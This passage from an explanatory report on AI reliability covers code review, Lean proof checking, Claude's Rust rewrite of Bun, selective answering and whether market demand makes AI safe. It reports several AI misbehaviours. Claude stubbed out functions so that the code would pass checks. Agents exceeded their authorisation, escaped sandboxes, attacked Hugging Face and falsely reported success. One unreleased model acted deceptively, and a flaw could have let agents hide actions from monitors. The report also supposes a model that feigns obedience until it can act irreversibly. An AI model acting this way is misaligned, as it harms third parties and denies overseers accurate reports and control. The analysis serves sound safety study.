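At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The next table shows how reviewing changed.

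| Kind of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| At least one person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without a comment stayed at about half. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Because there were more pull requests overall, people commented on more in total, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

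Complacency could explain this, but so could workload, since reviewers with twice the work would comment on a smaller share of it even if they trusted the code no more than before. A silent approval also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to say. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They show that the amount of careful human checking barely kept up with the number of reviewers, so a company that plans for every change to get a thorough review also has to plan for enough reviewers to do it.

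The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers had let many more bad changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the changes were good enough to need less review, or the AI reviewers caught much of what people would have caught, or the missed failures had not yet come to light. The researchers found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out that quality suffered, because their measures miss security holes, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

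Human review also remained slow where it took place. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. They attracted slightly more comments but no extra rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from the reviewers. The company's count of merged pull requests reflects the faster writing but none of this extra reviewing.

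### What a proof checker guarantees

Some checks can run automatically, so they take little effort and work as well on the thousandth result as on the first. Mathematics has the strictest checks. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof in full detail. A computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so *d* is practically 1 for gaps in the logic.

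In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results from an internal version of its Astra model. The paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, and that the internal model also wrote a Lean proof for each. A mathematician who doubted one of these arguments could have a computer check it without trusting the model.

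A later OpenAI release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

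One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, adds that the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign because the next step no longer follows.

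Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The failures matter because the more wrong proofs a model produces, the more of them can get past an imperfect check.

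Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 400 and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. If reviewers accept all the correct proofs and catch 95% of the wrong ones, they accept 580 proofs, of which 180, or nearly a third, are wrong. If the model had solved 3,200 problems, the same reviewers would let through only 40 wrong proofs, about 1% of those they accepted. When a model's success rate is low, its accepted proofs are therefore reliable only if the check is nearly perfect. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the error rate in OpenAI's release.

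Human checking is also slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. He warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so hard to understand that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The model took about three hours of computing for an average result, so it can produce such papers much faster than experts can read them.

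A person still needs to read the statement that a Lean proof establishes. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains, Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but writes "some even number" by mistake. Lean will then accept a trivial proof, because 4 is 2 + 2.

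The translation between ordinary mathematics and Lean can go wrong in other ways too. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the written paper did not match its Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, in which case the computer did not check the one mathematicians were trying to follow.

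Even with these limits, a proof checker saves people a lot of work. A mathematician who trusts Lean has to read the statement and its definitions but not the proof, which may be hundreds of pages long. People still have to read the statement carefully, and they can miss errors through inattention, as they can in any other check.

### What a test suite misses

Most software has no proof of correctness, but programmers can write tests, each of which runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. In May 2026 a test suite was the main check on an unusually large piece of AI work. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust rules out many of the memory errors that kept causing Bun to crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the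 work in detail. Sumner is not a neutral observer, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once for 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Most of the tests could run unchanged on the new version because they were written in TypeScript, not in the language of either version of Bun. On one operating system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons.

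Claude sometimes found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked it to make the code compile as valid Rust, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. The code compiled, but those functions did nothing. Sumner told the copies of Claude that reviewed the work to reject such workarounds, and he says the problem went away within hours. Before accepting the finished translation, he also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

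At least two copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious errors, such as code that would have released the same memory twice. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a review by Claude adds less than one by an equally good but independent checker.

Sumner accepted the translation once it passed every test on every supported system. People later found 19 new faults, which the team has fixed. Several of them show what the tests had missed:

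- One necessary instruction was inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users run, so the instruction disappeared there but still worked in the version that programmers use for debugging.
- Some text in a two-byte format had an odd number of bytes. The old program ignored the leftover byte, but the new one crashed.
- Claude left a temporary number in the code, which reduced the quantity of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects had more.
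- A formatting mistake added a stray letter to names on the screen, so that "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

Each fault appeared only under conditions that no test had covered, so the number of tests is a poor guide to the remaining risk. By the rule of three, 1.4 million comparisons without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about two in a million, but the rule requires a random sample of what users do. Programmers instead choose tests to cover particular features and past bugs. Claude also kept revising the code until the tests passed, so they could all pass even if the code failed more often in use.

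The translation still seems to have been worthwhile. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic's programming tool has run on it since June with few users noticing a change. A count of bugs doesn't measure how serious they are, and the 19 faults are only the ones people have found so far. The team has since added a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun around the clock. By July it had run 100 billion trials, which led to about 15 fixes.

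A test suite works well as a check when it already exists, covers most of what users need and comes from someone other than the system under test. Bun had such a suite because its programmers had spent years writing it. If a model writes both a program and its tests, both can contain the same mistake about what the program should do, and the faulty program will pass.

### Answering only when confident

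A system can also reduce the need for checking by declining tasks it is likely to get wrong, which is called *selective answering*. Its *coverage* is the share of tasks it accepts, and its accuracy is the share of those it gets right. A system that answers only when its confidence is high will usually have higher accuracy and lower coverage. Neither figure means much without the other, since a useless system that declined every task would also make no errors.

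Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 950 right. After working out each refund, but before paying it, the agent rates its confidence.

| Confidence | Refunds | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 698 | 99.7% |
| Medium | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| Low | 100 | 66 | 66% |

The office can let the agent pay refunds when its confidence is high and give the rest to staff. As before, a correct refund is worth 5, a wrong one costs 200, each refund staff handle is worth 1, and running the agent costs 0.1 per request.

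| Arrangement | Coverage | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | 0% | n/a | 1,000 |
| Agent pays every refund | 100% | 95% | −5,350 |
| Agent declines low-confidence refunds | 90% | 98.2% | 1,220 |
| Agent declines low- and medium-confidence refunds | 70% | 99.7% | 3,290 |

An agent that would lose the office a lot of money by paying every refund is worth more than three times as much as the staff alone if it declines 30% of them. Average accuracy is a misleading guide to how many refunds the agent should decline. When it declines only the low-confidence refunds, it gets 98.2% of the rest right, which is just above the break-even rate. But that average combines 700 refunds that it gets nearly all right with 200 of which it gets 14 wrong. The office loses money when the agent handles those 200, so it should leave them to its staff.

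Selective answering also combines well with checking. Suppose a clerk catches every mistake and each check costs 1. Checking all 1,000 refunds gives a total value of 3,700. Checking only the 300 with low or medium confidence, and letting the other 700 through, gives about 4,000. The clerk also finds a mistake in about one refund out of six instead of one in 20, which should help them stay alert if people pay more attention when mistakes are common.

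All of this depends on discrimination, which is whether the agent's confidence is higher on its successes than on its failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that good discrimination lets users set a reliable threshold for accepting results. If the refund agent assigned its confidence ratings at random, it would be right about 95% of the time in every group. Declining to handle 300 refunds would leave its accuracy at 95%, and the office would lose about 3,500, which is less than before only because the agent would be handling fewer refunds.

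An accurate agent can still have poor discrimination. In the Princeton study's GAIA tests, the most accurate agent's confidence ratings separated its correct answers from its errors little better than random ratings would. Declining the tasks it was least sure about would therefore have removed few errors for each correct answer lost.

An office can also run the agent several times on the same request and pass the request to staff when the results differ. This doesn't rely on the agent's assessment of its own accuracy, and it works well for errors that vary between runs. It fails when the agent makes the same mistake every time, because the results then match.

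## Does the demand for useful products make AI reliable?

Checking an AI system's work takes time, and a system that declines difficult tasks leaves them for somebody else. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes. Some people draw a much bigger conclusion. They start from the claim that unreliable machines are useless and reason as follows:

1. Nobody will buy an AI system that they can't rely on.
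2. Developers want to sell their systems, so they will make them reliable.
3. A reliable system does what people want, so it will also be safe.

Competition for customers doesn't guarantee that companies will make AI safe without special effort from governments or campaigners. Buyers need only the break-even reliability for their own job, and a program that proposes research ideas can be worth buying at a success rate of 1%. A developer may go beyond break-even to charge a higher price, but has no commercial reason to continue once the next improvement costs more than it earns.

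### The case that safety sells

Early chatbots give the argument some support. Belfield (2023), in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, points out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it made racist statements. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that invented academic papers, after three days in 2022. ChatGPT reached 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model to respond to requests for forbidden content. Belfield concludes that companies should invest in safety out of self-interest, though he also expects regulation to require it.

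These examples are too few to separate the effect of safety from the effect of a better product. They also show how much unreliability customers will accept. People paid for GPT-4 even though OpenAI's own report (2023) called it "not fully reliable" and advised care wherever reliability mattered.

In a 2023 post, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected governments, journalists, company boards and employees, as well as customers, to demand convincing evidence of safety. He doubted that a company could deploy a future model throughout the economy if it couldn't make sure the model obeyed the law. He concluded that a developer should spend more on *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, if it wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

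Aschenbrenner did not think the problem would be solved without deliberate effort. He wrote that existing methods depend on human supervision, and that people will be unable to supervise models whose work is too complicated to check. He thought nobody was on course to solve this, and he expected society's reaction to be intense but clumsy.

Others argue more narrowly that an agent loses much of its commercial value if it ignores instructions, so developers will either make agents obedient or try hard and visibly fail. One participant in the forum thread *ceselder's shortform* says alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents, since no company wants its product to leak users' personal details. A commenter who replied partly agrees, but doubts that the profit motive will lead companies to fund some essential research, such as studying models' inner workings or preventing models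 from scheming.

### Failures that buyers do not notice or pay for

Demand discourages a fault only if buyers notice it and bear the cost. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents, and each completed job is worth $50 to it. The cautious agent stops to ask when it is unsure, and completes 80 of every 100 jobs. The persistent agent completes 90, but once in every 100 jobs it goes into another firm's files without permission, which costs that firm $2,000. The persistent agent earns the company an extra $500 per 100 jobs, so the company will choose it unless it knows about the damage and has to pay for it.

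Real agents have done unnoticed damage of this kind. India's computer emergency agency announced in October 2026 that AI agents on research and evaluation tasks had exceeded their authorisation and reached the business records of Indian organisations. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of the organisations had noticed. The developers found every case in their own reviews and reported it. One of the organisations was a contractor to an American company whose data the agents were using, so it was apparently not a customer of the developer.

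Even the agent's owner may not know that it failed. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine.

Another reason security holes in software are easy to overlook is that the program still works. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a test of coding agents on 200 tasks from real projects. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the coding tool Cursor, met the functional requirements on 72.6% of tasks but the security requirements on only 29%. A buyer who runs the program and sees that it works will overestimate the agent.

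Public incident reports often lack the details buyers need to identify a faulty model and switch away from it. Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 reported cases of agents doing harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 12% of the disclosures named the exact model and version.

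Advocates of the market argument can answer that a failure also influences buyers it did not harm. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several large and mid-sized American banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. One source quoted in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) said the attack had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models.

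The banks, however, responded mainly by containing their agents. They restricted which systems the agents could use and how long the agents could work, and denied them access to passwords. All major American banks still deploy agents. Better containment may make the banks safer, but it doesn't protect someone who runs the same model without those controls.

### Failures too rare for one customer to see

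Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A customer that gives it 1,000 tasks a month has about a 1.2% chance of seeing a disaster in a year, so nearly every customer could call the agent reliable. But if all the customers together give it ten million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

The developer can discover such a failure much more easily than any customer, and may be able to correct it after the early cases, as software companies have always done. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on the wiki page *GPT-4*, accepts that this approach might work for a few more generations of products. The approach fails once a single mistake would be disastrous, or once an AI system behaves well only where somebody might catch it misbehaving.

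A developer may also be unable to pay for the worst failures. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's worth at $800 billion, which would cover only 16% of the damage. Anthropic's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so if they considered only money, they would spend too little on preventing the remaining 84%.

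Aschenbrenner answers that society would never allow a company to deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, any more than a regulator would approve a medicine with that risk. He may be right, but he is then predicting how governments and the public will act, and giving up the claim that demand for useful products is enough. His prediction also depends on people recognising the danger before deployment.

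Some of the danger arises before a model goes on sale. The OpenAI models that bypassed their restrictions in July and September 2026 were experimental, so customers had no chance to reject them. A later boycott might punish the developer, but it can't undo what a model did during training or testing.

### Reliability and the right goal

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce subscription cancellations, and the agent hides the cancellation page. This works on 99 of every 100 websites the agent manages, whatever their layout, and the agent reports 99% confidence. By the usual measures, the agent is consistent, robust and well calibrated. But those measures compare its results with a definition of success that omits honest treatment of customers, which the company also cares about.

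Someone who expects the market to produce safety can object that trapping customers was never the agent's intended function. Reliability means performing the intended function, so a proper test would count each hidden page as a failure. By that definition, making reliable products solves a large part of alignment. But it is hard to tell whether a particular product is reliable, because buyers can test only for failures they have thought of, and an agent with the wrong goal may pass all of those tests.

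A sufficiently capable system might even behave well because it had the wrong goal. If its developer would retrain it for disobeying, the system could obey until it had a chance to do something nobody could reverse. Years of good service would then be no evidence of its goal. Greater reliability would make such a system more dangerous. One critic compares it to a group planning a coup, whose intended victims would be better off if the plotters were forgetful.

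A better answer from the advocates is that customers don't have to detect scheming themselves. Laboratory experiments might catch a model scheming, and customers could rely on a government institute to judge the evidence, as patients rely on a medicines regulator. Customers would then have a selfish reason to prefer the developer whose models passed. This could work if the experiments can detect scheming, which is least certain for the most capable models.

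Some systems with the wrong goals also make money. Social media companies profit from programs that choose posts to hold users' attention, whether or not users are later glad they spent the time. An agent that learned to avoid a bank's fraud checks would please an owner who noticed only that payments went through. In *Why AI safety should be for profit*, Kat Woods objects that customers usually want their own lives to improve immediately and don't care whether a purchase makes the world better.

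Chatbot users provide some evidence on each side. In 2025, one participant in an online discussion said that they and many others had switched to more capable models even though those models blatantly lied. The same year, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much. Companies respond to faults that users can see and dislike, but a chatbot that flattered people more subtly might have been popular.

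### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

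OpenAI held back a model that was better at complex tasks because it was worse at following limits. The company had designed the model for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, whose users need to know what an agent has done before they can check the work. This decision is the best recent example for people who expect customers to demand obedient AI.

The tests also revealed a conflict between two things that customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Customers notice an abandoned task at once but may never learn that an agent exceeded its permissions. Demand could therefore lead developers to favour persistence over obedience unless they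 test for both, as OpenAI did.

We also cannot tell how much of the decision was commercial. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the July attack and later incidents, and its managers may also have cared about safety for its own sake. Whatever the motives, the decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because a model disobeys.

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, a closed test environment. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the training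 run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, and any other use of tools, for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed environments. The agents found weaknesses that the company had not known about, and it repaired them and blocked internet access.

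The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

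The pauses are evidence that a developer will accept delay after a failure. But they came after incidents in training and testing, so they provide little evidence about whether demand for good products prevents incidents.

OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Mint, the company announced on 3 September that this model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit new weaknesses in secure systems without step-by-step human help. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found this model more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These results don't show how often customers' agents would carry out such attacks.

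### Do firms wait for reliable agents?

If firms refused to use unreliable agents, the known faults of 2026 models should have kept agents out of most offices. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those from a year earlier. In the table, "scaling" means that a firm had gone beyond trials, and "large" means that it had revenue of at least $1 billion.

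| What respondents said | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their large firm was scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| Their smaller firm was scaling agents | about 22% | 22% |
| AI had added something to their firm's profit | about 37% | 37% |
| AI had added at least 5% to profit and "significant" value | about 6% | about 6% |

Large firms started using agents before the agents were nearly perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the leading models when McKinsey ran its survey, and *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that it committed rule violations of medium or high severity on 12% of tasks in the Princeton study.

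Unreliable agents are one possible explanation for the flat profit figures, but Tinkoff and colleagues did not measure reliability, and their results fit several others. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their firm's use of AI. Nearly three-quarters of those who reported the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how their firm worked, compared with a quarter of the rest. The high-gain group's firms also spent more on AI, had more committed leaders, and were more likely to have decided when a person must check the results. This group had only 92 people, and the survey can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether firms that were already doing well could afford more AI.

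The answers are also people's own estimates, and few employees can know how much of a large company's profit comes from AI. The survey closed on 8 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show how firms reacted to the most serious incidents.

There is better evidence that firms allow for unreliability in the way they use agents. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study by Pan and colleagues (a different Pan from the reliability engineer), which found in early 2026 that 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of all the agents, 93% worked for human users and the rest served other software. These limits reduce the damage from a mistake and let a firm profit from an agent before its developer makes it reliable. Customers will also pay less to have a fault removed when they can easily work around it.

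Unreliability may still keep many customers away. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Canadian parliamentarians that lack of trust was the main barrier to AI adoption. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he blamed developers for trying to build one system that could replace people at everything. He thought that tools built and tested for particular purposes would do more for the economy. If he is right, there is plenty of unmet demand for reliability, but leading developers have so far chosen to pursue an all-purpose replacement for people instead.

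### Why usefulness is not evidence of safety

A product can be useful without being reliable or safe, so we can't conclude that a system is either just because people use it and profit from it. Builders used asbestos for decades because it was cheap and resisted fire, and during that time its dust killed people.

A system can succeed commercially because the alternative is worse, because its users catch most of its mistakes, or because its mistakes harm somebody else. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. This suggests they found it useful, but it doesn't show how often it was wrong or how much time they spent correcting it. AI may not even have made them more productive, since the developers in METR's first trial expected it to speed them up when it was slowing them down.

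Heavy use can also be a poor measure of results. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study of 100,000 software developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, which found that AI agents raised coding activity by 180% but releases of finished products by only 30%. The study found no appreciable effect on how much people used the apps.

A long record of use is better evidence than popularity, but the rule of three works only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A firm whose agent has saved it money for a year can see the savings in its accounts, but often can't be sure it would have noticed a failure. If the agent opened another company's files, for example, the only trace may be in a log that nobody has read.
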